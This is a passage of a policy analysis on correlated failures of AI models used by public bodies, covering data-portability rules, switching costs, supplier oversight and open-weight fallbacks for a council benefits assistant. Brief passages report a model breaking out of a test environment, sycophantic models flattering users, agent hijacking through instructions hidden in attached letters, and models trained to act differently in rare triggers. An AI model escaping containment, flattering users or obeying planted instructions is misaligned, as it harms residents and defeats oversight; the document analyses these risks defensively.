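Nobody designed these rules to reduce correlated failure, and studies of them measured prices, customer departures and market shares, not how often networks failed together. Market shares are still relevant because the expected squared harm from independent failures rises with the concentration index. The average mobile market in Lyons's price data had an index of 3,790, close to the figures for AI models given earlier. Portability didn't reliably lower concentration, so it can't be counted on to reduce harm that way.

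The studies also measured ordinary switching, which is slow. Even after the long-run increase that Lyons estimates, fewer than 3% of customers would leave their network in an average month. More would presumably leave after a serious fault, but the data don't show how many could switch at once or whether the other networks would have the capacity to take them.

There is better evidence that portability helps customers leave poor-quality providers. AT&T's customers left a network that dropped their calls, and the risk of losing customers gives any provider a reason to fix its faults. This could make failures rarer even if most customers stayed with a few providers. But callers notice when a call drops. A carer who gets a plausible but wrong answer about her benefits has no reason to complain, and her council won't switch providers over an error it doesn't know about.

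Customers who changed companies sometimes still depended on the same equipment. AT&T and MCI both relied on local telephone companies to connect calls to homes and offices. A business that moved its toll-free number from AT&T to MCI was better protected against a fault in AT&T's long-distance network, but an equipment failure at the local exchange could still cut off its callers. Similarly, some mobile companies own no network and rent capacity from a national operator. A customer who moves from that operator to one of these companies keeps her number but still loses service in the same outages as before.

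Portability may even add a common cause of failure. When the digits of a number identified the company, networks could route a call from the number alone. Once numbers could move between companies, networks needed up-to-date records of which company served each one, and a serious error in a shared database could misdirect calls to customers of several companies at once.

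## Would portability rules for AI reduce correlated failure?

A phone number works the same way on every network, but the council's benefits assistant is built around a model that stays with its provider. A portability rule could help the council move the assistant's prompts, records, settings and connections, but not the model, where an alignment failure usually starts.

### What the council could take with it

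The EU's Data Act lets customers who leave a cloud provider take their "exportable data" and "digital assets", terms that the European Commission's *FAQ Data Act versione 1.4 22 gennaio 2026* (2026) explains. Exportable data covers what the customer puts into a service and gets out of it, along with metadata from its use, but excludes the provider's intellectual property and trade secrets. Digital assets are things the customer needs in order to use its data elsewhere, such as security settings and access controls. The customer can take these only if its right to use them doesn't depend on the contract it is leaving.

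If the Act covers the council's model service, these definitions would probably work out as follows:

| Part of the service | Can the council take it? | What happens with a new model? |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | Yes | The same words may produce different behaviour |
| Logs of questions and answers | Yes | They help with testing, but the old answers may be wrong |
| Stored memory | Probably | The new model may use the notes differently |
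| Fine-tuning examples | Yes | The council has to pay for training again |
| Fine-tuned weights | Probably not | The council starts without them |
| Test suite | Yes | The questions carry over, but the results don't |
| Tool connections | Mostly | They work, but the model may use the tools differently |
| The old model's learned behaviour | No | The new model has its own |

The council can also pass on the old model's faults by reusing its data. Suppose it fine-tunes the new model on 5,000 logged answers that residents rated highly, so that the new assistant sounds like the old one. If the old model was sycophantic, many of those answers will be flattering, and the new model will learn to flatter too. Using the old answers as the answer key for tests creates a similar problem, because a correct answer from the new model would count as an error wherever the old answer was wrong. A council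 that leaves because of an alignment failure therefore needs to check its logs before reusing them.

The economic consultancy Fideres suggests that AI could become good enough to convert workflows, connectors and fine-tuned configurations from one provider's system to another's, though it regards this as an open question. Someone would still have to test the converted systems, and if all 20 agencies used the same conversion tool, they could all end up with the same errors.

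### Why a working connection is not enough

A request to a model is a structured message containing the model's name, the instructions, the conversation so far and settings such as the maximum answer length. Many providers accept requests in the format OpenAI popularized, and programs such as LiteLLM translate between formats. To switch providers, the council's software may need little more than a new model name, address and access key. Besanson (2026), in *The Inference Bottleneck*, observes that businesses increasingly put translation software like this between their applications and the models, which may lower switching costs over time.

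The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic released in November 2024 and other large providers later adopted, does a similar job for tools. If the council's assistant could look up and change benefit records, a conversation with the carer might work like this:

1. A small program connected to the records system, called an MCP server, lists the available tools. For each one it gives a description in words and the inputs the tool needs.
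2. The assistant's software passes this list to the model with the carer's message.
3. If the model's response calls for a tool, it contains the tool's name and the inputs.
4. The software sends these to the MCP server, which runs the tool and returns the result.
5. The software passes the result to the model, which writes an answer or calls for another tool.

The council can change models and keep the same records system, server and tool descriptions, but step 3 depends on the model. Suppose one tool pauses a payment, and its description says to use it when a carer's earnings may exceed the limit. The old model always looked up the carer's earnings first, while the new one pauses the payment as soon as the carer mentions a job. Both models send valid requests, and the protocol delivers either without an error.

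The council therefore has to repeat its safety tests. If the new model handles 300 realistic cases without wrongly pausing a payment, the council can be about 95% confident that the error rate in similar cases is below 1%. With 10,000 carers, a rate just under 1% could still mean nearly 100 wrongly paused payments. The old model's error-free results on the same 300 cases are little evidence about the new model, because the two have different weights.

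Safeguards outside the model are much easier to carry over to a new one. If the council's software requires a caseworker to approve every pause, that rule applies whichever model requests the pause. The caseworker can still make mistakes, but the council doesn't have to rely on the new model to wait for approval.

A shared MCP server can also become a common cause of failure. Like the misleading guidance described earlier, an error in the server could reach all 20 agencies regardless of which models they use.

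### Which rules apply to AI models

The Data Act's switching rules apply to "data processing services", which give customers on-demand access to computing resources that they can configure and scale. Latham & Watkins' *EU Data Act* raises the question of whether AI sold as a service counts. The Maltese lawyer Ian Gauci, in *The EU Data Act and Generative AI*, argues that a programming interface sold to businesses and priced by the token probably does, because the customer is essentially buying computing resources. The case is clearer for models sold through a large cloud platform, such as Amazon Bedrock.

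Gauci thinks consumer chatbots probably fall outside the rules, because their users pay for answers, much as a music subscriber pays for songs. Business versions are harder to classify, since customers may be able to manage workspaces and deploy fine-tuned models. The Commission's guidance isn't binding, and the EU's Court of Justice may have to decide which services the rules cover.

Even if the Act covers the council's model service, it has large gaps. Gauci notes it provides no way to obtain a model's weights or training data. The European Commission says the old provider does not have to help rebuild the service at the new one. A custom-built application may also be exempt from some of the switching rules, although the model service underneath it could still be covered. Negotiators are also considering changes to the Act. According to Greenberg Traurig's *EU Digital Omnibus Package Proposes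 Amendments to Data Act*, the current draft would clarify whether cloud companies can charge penalties for leaving a fixed-term contract early.

The EU's Digital Markets Act applies to services that the European Commission has designated as important gateways between businesses and their customers. The Commission's *Review of Regulation (EU) 2022/1925* (2026), published in April, listed 23 such services, none of them an AI assistant. The Commission decided not to revise the law, but its *DMA Review* says the Commission will assess whether some AI services belong in the existing category of virtual assistants. Crofts reported in *AI assistants face EU review for possible ‘gatekeeper’ designation* (2026) that by June companies including Anthropic and OpenAI were giving the Commission user numbers for their assistants.

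The Commission has moved further on the cloud and operating-system layers around the models. It reached a preliminary finding that Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services should come under the law, according to Telecompaper's *Microsoft, AWS named gatekeepers under EU competition law*. In July 2026 it ordered Google to let Android users start rival AI assistants by voice and have them act inside other apps. The deadline is July 2027, according to Telecompaper's *Google given a year to open up Android to other AI assistants*. Google objected that giving outside apps such deep access would be a serious security risk, as Siddiqui reported in *Rival AI assistants could soon gain full access to Android features* (2026). The order should make it easier for people to change the assistant on their phones, but it won't help a council change the model behind its benefits service.

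The United States has instead relied on federal purchasing policy. In April 2025, the White House's Office of Management and Budget issued Memorandum M-25-22, which directs federal agencies to protect themselves against lock-in when they buy AI. It recommends contract terms including knowledge transfer from the supplier, data and model portability, and clear pricing. Model portability can't do much when only the provider can run the model, because the agency never receives the weights. The memorandum excludes national security systems, so it didn't govern the Pentagon's use of Claude on classified networks. Memorandum M-26-04, issued in December 2025, mainly concerns the truthfulness and political neutrality of the language models that agencies buy.

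None of these rules requires agencies to use different models. They can shorten the time an agency needs to leave a provider, but the agency still chooses what to switch to.

### Faster exit and less diversity

Easier switching helps a service recover sooner after a fault, but it can also reduce diversity, so that more services share the fault at the start.

In the earlier example, free switching raised the expected squared harm from 1.4 to 4.0, because 20 agencies split among three providers all moved to the same model. That comparison ignored how long each failure lasts. Suppose harm builds up every month until the agencies have noticed the fault and moved to a model without it. If each provider develops a fault in 1% of months, the expected harm is roughly

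0.01 × (sum of the squared group sizes) × (months to notice + months to switch).

Before a portability rule, 20 agencies are split 8, 6 and 6 among three models, and switching takes six months. The rule cuts the switching time to one month, but all 20 agencies move to the leading model.

| Arrangement | Months to switch | Harm if noticed at once | Harm if noticed after six months |
|---|---|---|---|
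| Split 8–6–6, hard to switch | 6 | 8.2 | 16.3 |
| All on one model, easy to switch | 1 | 4.0 | 28.0 |
| Split 8–6–6, easy to switch | 1 | 1.4 | 9.5 |

The portability rule halves the harm from a failure that everyone notices at once, such as a loss of access, even though every agency now uses the same model. It increases the harm from a fault that stays hidden for more than about 1.6 months.

The assumption that all 20 agencies would choose the same model is extreme. On OpenRouter, a marketplace where switching is easy, the concentration index for many kinds of work was between 3,000 and 5,000. At 5,000, the rule would reduce harm unless faults stayed hidden for more than about ten months. Public bodies might converge more than OpenRouter's customers because they have similar needs and often follow the same official advice, but nobody has measured whether they do.

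Agencies that share a model and warn one another may also find its faults sooner. If each agency has a 5% chance of noticing a fault in any week, as assumed earlier, the first detection takes an average of about a week and a half in a group of 20, three weeks in a group of 8 and nearly four in a group of 6. On those assumptions, free switching reduces the harm from 9.2 to 5.4, even with every agency on one model.

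Premise 5 is therefore quite plausible for a loss of access and for obvious faults. It is much weaker for a problem like sycophancy in benefits advice, which could last for months before anyone connected the complaints. The best result in the table comes from combining easy switching with a split between providers, but a portability rule only makes switching easier.

### When everyone leaves at once

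The calculation also assumes that 20 agencies can switch as quickly as one, even though the provider's other customers may be leaving at the same time. Menlo Ventures estimated that Anthropic received 55% of business spending on access to models in 2026. If spending is a rough guide to computing load, the remaining providers would have to more than double their capacity to take over all of Anthropic's work. With 10% spare capacity, they could take over about 8% of that work.

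A cloud company that hosts several providers' models might supply some of the missing capacity by reassigning machines from the faulty model to another one. That would take time, and it wouldn't help if the cloud company caused the failure.

Government approvals can also delay a switch. If a security team can approve four services a month, the last of the 20 agencies will wait five months, even if each could have moved in one month by itself. A ministry would have to decide in advance who goes first. It might put the benefits office ahead of the museums, which can do without their AI assistants for a while.

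A queue like this creates pressure to skip tests. Suppose the most popular replacement has a 10% chance of containing a serious fault, and proper testing would catch four out of five such faults. The chance that the agencies all move to another faulty model is then 2% if they test it first and 10% if they don't. Switching the assistants off and sending people to a telephone line may be safer than a hurried move, if the line has enough staff.

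### Does the threat of leaving make providers safer?

Supporters of portability can reply that most of its benefit comes from customers being able to leave, even if they never do, because the risk of losing customers gives the provider a reason to prevent faults and fix them quickly.

Besanson's model shows how this could work for one kind of bad behaviour. A provider sells access to its model to companies that make applications, and also sells an application of its own. By giving its rivals slower responses or fewer features, it can win some of their users, but it loses access fees from any rivals that leave. Worse service for rivals is profitable only if

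αmS(1 − S + s) > fρη/q.

The left side is the gain from winning users, which depends on how much of an application's quality comes from the model service (α), the provider's profit margin on its own application (m), and the market shares of that application (S) and each rival (s). The right side is the fees lost, which depend on the access fee (f), the chance that a rival uses the service (ρ), the quality the rival receives (q), and how strongly rivals respond to a change in quality (η).

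For example, if α is 0.6, m is 1, S is 0.4 and s is 0.1, the gain is about 0.17. If f is 0.2 and both ρ and q are 0.8, the loss is 0.2 times η. The provider therefore profits by degrading its rivals' service if η is 0.5, which makes the loss 0.1, but not if η is 1, which makes it 0.2. (In the full model, the other quantities would also adjust.) Easier switching raises η, because η includes rivals that move to another provider or send part of their work elsewhere.

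This supports the general idea that a credible threat to leave disciplines providers, but it applies only indirectly to a benefits office. The council doesn't compete with its model provider, although the company that sells the council a letter-writing tool might. Besanson also models the quality of the service, such as its speed and features, rather than its safety. If councils choose models by how satisfied residents are with the answers, easy switching could lead them all to the model that flatters residents most.

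Discipline would also have to be strong to make up for lost diversity. If easier switching moved the agencies from an 8–6–6 split to a single model, the provider's failure rate would have to fall by about two-thirds to keep expected squared harm at 1.4, assuming failures lasted as long as before.

Another reply is that portability helps small providers survive. In the earlier example, a council planning two years ahead wouldn't pay £150,000 to move to a model that saved it £60,000 a year. If moving cost £30,000, it would switch, and a small provider with a good model for benefits work could win its first public customer. Without small providers, agencies would have no alternative to the large ones. But the same low cost lets the council leave the small provider when a larger one improves. In the mobile market, small companies gained customers, but large ones tended to stay dominant.

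A more serious objection to portability is that fiercer competition could reduce spending on safety. Consider a provider deciding whether to delay a release for a month of extra tests, which would cut the chance of a serious fault from 5% to 2%. Some invented figures show what is at stake:

| | Hard to switch | Easy to switch |
|---|---|---|
| Business lost if customers notice a fault | £10 million | £50 million |
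| Business lost through a month's delay | £50,000 | £500,000 |
| Expected saving from the tests if customers notice every fault | £300,000 | £1.5 million |
| Expected saving if they notice a quarter of faults | £75,000 | £375,000 |

If customers notice every fault, the tests are worth the delay whether switching is hard or easy, and they are more valuable when it is easy. If customers notice only a quarter of faults, the tests are worth the delay only when switching is hard. This result assumes that easy switching makes delay ten times as costly but a known fault only five times as costly. If the cost of a known fault rose more than the cost of delay, competition would encourage testing even when many faults stayed hidden.

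Buyers can change these incentives. If every public contract required the same safety tests before an update, no bidder could gain public customers by skipping the tests. Publishing the results would also increase the share of faults that customers notice. Providers already compete hard for new customers, so a portability rule wouldn't be what starts that competition.

A rule that covered only public bodies would probably put little extra pressure on providers, whether to improve safety or to cut corners, because government appears to account for only a small share of AI spending. A rule like the Data Act, which also covers private customers, could add much more pressure.

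### Measures aimed at correlation itself

A government that wants fewer simultaneous failures has more direct options than making it easier to switch.

| Measure | Do fewer services share the fault? | Is recovery faster? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reserving purchases for a second provider | Yes | Yes, because an approved alternative is already in use | Both providers may have the same fault |
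| Rehearsing switchovers | No | Yes | It helps only after someone notices the fault |
| Reporting dependencies | Not by itself | Yes, because agencies can warn one another | Suppliers may not report changes |
| Overseeing critical suppliers | No, but faults may be rarer | Possibly | Overseers may look mainly for outages |

If a ministry reserved 6 of the 20 agencies for a second provider and left 14 with the leading one, the expected squared harm would fall from 4.0 to 2.3. If half of each provider's risk came from a common cause, the expected squared harm would fall only to 3.2. The evidence on correlation between providers makes this smaller benefit more realistic. The ministry should therefore choose the second model partly for how differently it fails from the first. It also has to apply the reservation rule to models rather than software suppliers.

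A second supplier doesn't protect a buyer from every kind of failure. In the early 1980s, IBM wanted a second source for the Intel processor in its personal computers, and AMD made the chip under licence. This protected IBM if Intel's factories couldn't deliver. But because both companies used Intel's design, a mistake in that design would have affected AMD's chips too.

If the second model's weaker answers cost each of the six agencies and its users £30,000 a year, reserving a share for that model costs £180,000 a year. That could be worthwhile insurance for hospitals that cover for one another but a waste of money for museums. As the earlier hospital example suggests, the ministry should also make the split within each group of agencies that share work or check one another's decisions.

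Rehearsals are cheaper. The council could send a tenth of its questions to the backup model for a day every few months and have staff check the answers. This would show whether the prompts still work, how long approval takes and which tests the backup fails. A rehearsal by one agency wouldn't reveal a shortage of capacity, so several agencies would sometimes have to rehearse together.

Some companies keep their alternatives running all the time. The payments company Form3 runs its services across several clouds at once, as Wraight reported in *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties* (2026). A public body that ran two AI models this way could move its traffic between them within minutes and compare their answers every day. It would have to maintain two sets of prompts and tests, and might have to pay to transfer data between clouds.

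Reporting dependencies would make the other measures easier to carry out. A ministry can't reserve a share for a second provider if it doesn't know which models its agencies use. When one council finds a fault, the ministry could also use a register of models and versions to identify which other agencies to warn.

The UK's critical third-party regime is the most developed example of supplier oversight. It lets the Treasury designate suppliers whose failure could disrupt many financial firms at once, and three financial regulators then jointly oversee them. The first four designations took effect on 13 July 2026 and covered the cloud businesses of Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Oracle. The Treasury had found that more than 65% of UK organisations relied on these four companies for their infrastructure, according to *UK names Microsoft, Google, Amazon, Oracle 'critical'* (Stanciuc, 2026). In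 November the Treasury added BlackRock, Bloomberg, Bottomline, Broadridge and Form3.

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic is among the nine designated providers. Google, Microsoft and Amazon also develop AI models, but the Treasury designated their cloud businesses, and oversight covers only specific services they provide to the financial sector. It is unclear whether a model sold through one of those clouds would be covered. The law sets no limit on designations, so the Treasury could add a model developer, although the government expects the total to stay small, Wraight reports.

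A similar oversight regime for public services could be about as useful as a second provider. If oversight halved the failure rate of a model that all 20 agencies used, the expected squared harm would fall from 4.0 to 2.0, compared with 2.3 if the agencies were split 14–6 between two providers. But the overseers would have to test what the model tells people as well as whether it stays available.

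On 31 August 2026, the European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine under a different law, the Digital Services Act, which requires risk assessments, measures to reduce those risks and independent audits. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) explain in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* that these duties apply to ChatGPT's search function, which OpenAI says has 159.1 million users in the EU. An audit of that function might find a tendency that also affects public services built on the same model. But the council's assistant is a separate service, so someone would still have to test it on questions about carers' payments.

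## Open-weight fallbacks: independence and its price

A second closed model would give the council a fallback when its benefits assistant fails, but the company providing that model could also withdraw or change it. The council can keep its own copy of an open-weight model. According to premise 6, that copy would fail independently of the main model, and the risk of using it would be acceptable.

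### What a fallback consists of

Downloading the weights is the easiest part. A working fallback for the benefits assistant would need:

1. a stored copy of the weights, with a record of the exact version
2. computers with enough memory to run the model, or a contract with a host
3. prompts, safety checks and test questions that staff have adapted to it
4. a trigger, meaning a rule for when to switch and who decides
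5. regular rehearsals
6. staff who can start the model, watch it and fix it, including at weekends

Hardware can be a serious obstacle. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, has 3 trillion parameters (the numbers that make up its weights), according to *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026). At one byte each, they take up 3,000 gigabytes, so the council would need 16 AI chips with 192 gigabytes of memory each just to hold them. Compressing each parameter to half a byte would halve the number of chips but might change the model's answers. A model with 30 billion parameters would fit on one chip. It might be good enough for an assistant that answers from retrieved guidance, but the council would have to test that.

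Renting computers only when the main model fails looks cheaper, but other customers may want them in the same week. Even a company that has a model's weights can run short of capacity. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (Taboga, 2026) reports that Moonshot temporarily stopped taking new subscriptions when it launched an earlier model, Kimi K3, in July 2026, because demand exceeded its capacity.

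Li, He and colleagues (2026), in *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?*, found hosts that reported success while sending back an empty reply or an error message, so a trigger that switches models only when the main one returns an error could miss some failures. A better trigger would send the main model a question with a known answer every minute and check the reply. That catches a loss of access but not sycophancy, for which the council needs a rule based on its own tests. For example, a named manager might have to take the assistant offline the same day if the model gives flattering wrong answers to more than two of the 100 hopeful questions.

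### Idle or already working

A fallback can stand idle until the main model fails, or it can carry part of the daily load. An idle fallback is cheaper but tends to break without anyone noticing. For example, staff may improve the main model's prompts and forget to update the fallback's, an access key may expire, or the only engineer who knows how to start the fallback may leave.

Suppose there is a 3% chance each month that something like this breaks an idle fallback, and that any break is repaired at the next rehearsal. The fallback would then be out of order about 16% of the time with annual rehearsals and about 4% with quarterly ones.

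If the fallback answers a tenth of the questions every day, most breaks will be discovered within hours, but some residents will always get the weaker model. If the main model gets 2% of answers wrong and the fallback 4%, the overall error rate rises to 2.2%. The council could avoid this by having the fallback write answers that only staff see. Either way, the council would need to test the fallback at full load, because a system that can handle a tenth of the questions may not be able to handle all of them.

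### The same model on different hosts

Many hosts offer the same popular open models, so a council that doesn't want to run its own computers could use one host and keep another in reserve. Li and colleagues measured how much such hosts differed in the last three months of 2025, using data from AI Ping, a service that directs requests to different hosts. Several of the researchers work for the company behind AI Ping, which benefits if customers think the choice of host matters.

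Researchers found 23 hosts offering DeepSeek's V3 and R1 models. Prices for popular models were mostly close to the developer's own, but speed and the amount of text hosts accepted varied much more. Some hosts responded slowly to fewer than 0.3% of requests, and others to nearly 5%. A host with a low text limit might be unable to handle a question accompanied by several long passages of guidance.

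The format of requests also limited the choice of hosts. In tests of 18 hosts, an average of 12.2 per model supported OpenAI's format, but only 3.6 supported Anthropic's. A council that had written its software for Claude would therefore have fewer hosts to switch to, unless it used software to convert its requests.

Li and colleagues also point out that a model's name doesn't prove which weights a host is running. The host may have compressed or fine-tuned them, or added its own filters. The study didn't compare answer quality, so it doesn't show how often this matters. But if the council moves an open model to another host, it should repeat its safety tests. It should also repeat them from time to time on the same host, since Li and colleagues found that performance changed over the three months, often for the better.

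### What a downloaded copy protects against

Once the council has an open model's files on its own computers, nobody can withdraw them or change them without its knowledge. A working copy could have kept a service running while Claude Fable 5 was unavailable in June 2026. The council would also avoid retirement dates and updates like the one that made GPT-4o flatter its users. Using the model through a host gives less protection because the host can drop it, though the council could then look for another host.

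A government could forbid public bodies to use models from a certain country or company, and the council would then have to stop using its copy even though the files still worked.

Test results also stay valid longer, because the copy behaves the same way until somebody changes the prompts, the data or the software around it.

The disadvantage is that faults also remain, because no provider will send a repaired version to the council's computers. The council could fine-tune the weights itself, without anyone's permission, to make the model less sycophantic. But it would need people with the right skills, and it would have to test the model again, because training a model to stop flattering people might also make it refuse reasonable requests.

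### Would the fallback have the same faults?

Open models often learn from the closed models they might replace. Elmecker-Plakolm, Szpruch and colleagues (2026), in *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness*, note that developers routinely fine-tune open models on the outputs of a few leading models. For example, people have trained versions of open models from five companies on outputs attributed to Claude Opus 4.5. A council that uses Claude could choose one of these versions as its fallback without realising that it was trained on Claude's outputs.

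Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues studied whether training language models on another model's outputs gives them the same weaknesses. They measured how many different attacks (inputs designed to make a model misbehave) it took to defeat every model in a group. They then trained the models on outputs from DeepSeek-R1 and later from Claude Opus 4.6, and measured again. After training, fewer attacks were enough. In one group, this shared weakness grew faster than the weakness of individual models, so testing each model separately would have understated the change. The effect varied a lot in size between groups, and neither DeepSeek-R1 nor Claude Opus 4.6 consistently had the larger one.

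The study concerned deliberate attacks, not ordinary questions such as a carer asking about her payment. It also compared the students with one another, not with their teacher. It is therefore better evidence that 20 councils with different distilled fallbacks might share a weakness than that any one fallback would share the main model's faults.

Checking the training data for bad examples may not be enough to stop a model from inheriting its teacher's traits. Cloud and colleagues (2025) found that a student model can pick up a trait even when the teacher's outputs show no visible sign of it. The effect appeared only when both models started from the same base model. A fallback with a different base should therefore be safer from this hidden inheritance, but it could still learn to flatter by imitating flattering answers.

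Models can also have similar faults without one having learned from the other. *China AI model evaded testing, raising security concerns* (The Straits Times, August 2026) reported that, according to the US firm Frontier Security, Kimi K3 had broken out of a cybersecurity test environment made by the British government. Like the earlier incidents with American models, this doesn't prove a shared cause, but it makes it hard to assume that an open model will be free of a closed model's tendencies. Evidence that capable models from different companies make similar errors also weakens that assumption.

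If the council loses access to its model, the fallback helps as long as it works. On the earlier rough assumptions, that is 84% of the time with yearly rehearsals and 96% with quarterly ones. If the problem is sycophancy, somebody also has to notice the fault, and the fallback has to be free of it. If the chance of noticing is 50% and the chance that the fallback is free of the fault is 60%, the fallback helps in only 25% of cases with yearly rehearsals and 29% with quarterly ones. Raising the chance of noticing to 80% would do much more than rehearsing more often, bringing the quarterly figure to 46%.

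Premise 6's claim that the fallback is independent is therefore strong for a loss of access or a bad update, but weak for a tendency that many developers' training may produce. The council can improve its chances of choosing an independent fallback by asking which base model it comes from and which models' outputs it was trained on, if the developer discloses this. The council should also test the fallback on the hopeful questions before it has to rely on it.

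### How far behind are open models?

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured the capability gap between open and closed models on 3 December 2026. For each leading open model, it identified the first day on which a publicly available closed model had reached the same score on a general index. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337, which Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. Amazon's Ergo, the leading American open model, scored 323, which Claude Fable 5 had reached 177 days earlier. The best closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368.

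The size of the gap between open and closed models depends on the test. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) reports that the model scored 55 on a different general index at its launch in October, ahead of Fable 5.1 and behind only Claude Opus 5.5, which scored 58. The gap looks larger in cybersecurity. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, written for the research group Epoch AI, Barry found that the best open model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored about as well as the best closed models of six to seven months earlier. He made that comparison in October, before Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, warn that some of the scores come from only a few tests.

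Developers' own results may also make their models look better than they are. DeepSeek reported that its V4 model competed with the best American models on a range of tests. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models for the US government, chose its tests in advance and found that V4 did worse on some reasoning and agent tests that DeepSeek hadn't reported. Overall, it put V4 about eight months behind the leading American models, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*.

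A lag of a few months may not matter to the council, because all these comparisons are with the best closed models and public services often use older ones. In December 2026, a service still using Claude Sonnet 4, the model listed for GOV.UK Chat in 2025, would probably gain general capability by moving to Kimi K3.1 Pro, although it would still have to check the answers about carers' payments.

The gap could matter more for agents. Epoch AI gave six models 11 realistic tasks from its own office, such as analysing data and writing short research reports. Mantell and Stewart report that the leading closed models did best on well-defined tasks, while open models struggled even on those. A fallback might therefore answer questions well but be unsafe to trust with tools that change benefit records. The council could switch those tools off while the fallback runs.

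An open-weight fallback may also be slower. In Taboga's comparison, Kimi K3 produced about 33 tokens a second, Claude Fable 5 about 73, and GLM-5.2, an older and less capable open model, about 177. At those speeds, a 400-token answer would take about 12, 5 and 2 seconds, plus any time spent reasoning first. Someone checking a benefit rule can wait 12 seconds, but an emergency call handler may not be able to.

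### The risk to the world and the risk to one agency

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it can't take them back. Anyone can remove the safeguards, and no provider can watch for misuse or close an abuser's account. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) sets these risks against the main advantage, that users can adapt the models to their own needs.

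Some open models have weak safeguards even before anyone removes them. The nonprofit SaferAI found that GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking or dual-use biology tasks it was given, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. CAISI (2026) and the UK AI Security Institute published a joint test of Kimi K3's hacking abilities in July 2026, and CAISI reports that the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive operations.

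Developers have started to take some precautions. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, Z.ai released the model's weights only after two weeks of safety evaluation with security partners. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, still warned that open models with such strong hacking skills would make attacks considerably worse. OpenAI has a commercial interest in the question because it sells closed models, but independent work supports part of the concern. Lee (2026), in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, found that GLM-5.3 could turn published security fixes into working attacks before users had received the fixes.

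These are reasons to worry about a company publishing such a model, but much weaker reasons for a council to avoid one that is already public. A criminal who wants GLM-5.3 can download it whether or not the council does, so the council's copy adds almost nothing to the danger. The main exception is indirect, since companies might release more open models if governments spent a lot on them. That could matter for national policy, though it hardly matters for one council.

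The council should consider the extra risk to its own service and the people who use it. If the assistant accepts only questions about benefits, whether the model would help with dangerous biology matters little, and its resistance to agent hijacking matters much more. In this kind of attack, someone hides instructions in material that an agent reads, such as a letter attached to a claim, and the agent follows them. In a 2025 evaluation, CAISI found DeepSeek's models far more susceptible to hijacking than leading American ones. CAISI later assessed GLM-5.2 and described it as potentially more robust than the other Chinese open models it had tested.

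If the council runs a Chinese model on its own computers, with no outside connection, its residents' records don't go to the developer, whereas they might if it used the developer's online service. But a developer in any country could train a model to behave differently in rare situations that ordinary tests might never produce, and having the weights doesn't make this easy to detect.

CAISI's results call for some caution because its role includes advancing American leadership in AI, though it ran the Kimi K3 tests with a British institute, which makes national bias less likely. Neither body's published findings on these models cover benefits advice, so the council would still need to run its own tests, whatever those findings show. A government that ruled out Chinese models could use Ergo, but by Raschka's measure this would put it about three months further behind.

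Open weights have safety advantages too. Outside researchers can test the exact files the council runs without asking the developer for access, and their results will still apply a year later. If one of 20 councils finds a fault in the model they share, it can send the others the test and a fine-tuned repair. The council also controls the records of the model's outputs, which it will need if it has to reassess carers' claims.

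### Three kinds of fallback

A public body has at least two alternatives to an open-weight fallback. It can pay a second closed provider, or switch AI off and rely on staff with a simpler system.

| | Open-weight model | Second closed provider | Staff with a simpler system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can another company withdraw it? | No, if the agency runs its own copy | Yes | Usually not |
| Could it have the main model's tendencies? | Yes | Yes | Unlikely |
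| Who repairs its faults? | The agency | The provider | The agency |
| What limits it in a crisis? | Computers and skilled staff | Other customers switching at the same time | The number of people it can help |

### A benefits service

Suppose the council expects a 25% chance each year of losing its main model for 20 days. Each day without any replacement would cause £10,000 of harm through missed payments and extra work, so the expected harm is £50,000 a year. All figures in this example are invented. The share of harm avoided allows for fallbacks that fail or give worse answers.

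| Fallback | Yearly cost to the council | Harm avoided | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-weight model run by one council | £80,000 | 95% | −£32,500 |
| Open-weight model shared by 20 councils | £20,000 | 95% | £27,500 |
| Second closed provider | £25,000 | 85% | £17,500 |
| Official pages and extra telephone staff | £10,000 | 50% | £15,000 |

An open-weight fallback is a waste of money for one council but the best choice if 20 councils share it. The shared computers need enough capacity to serve all 20 at once, because councils that use the same main model will lose it on the same day. A bad prompt in the shared fallback could also affect every council, so each should test the fallback on its own questions.

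The result is sensitive to the yearly chance that the main model disappears. If that chance were 12.5%, the net benefit of the shared open model would fall to £3,750 and that of the pages and telephone staff to £2,500. The second closed provider would cost £3,750 more than it saved.

If the council instead discovers that its assistant is sycophantic, it shouldn't switch straight to another model, because that model might flatter carers too. Within minutes, it can take the assistant offline and send people to the official pages, which are the same whatever a carer hopes to read. It can then put the 100 hopeful questions to the open model and, if it has one, the second closed model. If either passes, the council can bring the assistant back on that model and move the extra staff to reassessing claims.

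The cheap fallback is therefore worth having for this service in any case. The shared open model is a reasonable addition if other councils join and a long loss of access seems likely enough. A council acting alone would probably do better with a second closed provider, especially if its host already offers one.

### An emergency line

An emergency line has far less time. Suppose its handlers answer 450 calls in the busiest hour, and an AI model writes their notes and suggests which calls are most urgent. A call takes six minutes with the model and eight without it, so losing the model raises the average number of busy handlers from 45 to 60. If the line has 60 handlers on shift, it then has no spare capacity and callers start to queue.

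If the line needed half an hour to start another model, 225 calls would arrive before it was running, so the first fallback has to be people, using a fixed list of questions to judge how urgent each call is. With 12 more handlers on call, 60 of 72 would be busy, which leaves some room for a surge. A line that had cut those 12 jobs because the AI model saved time would have lost its best fallback.

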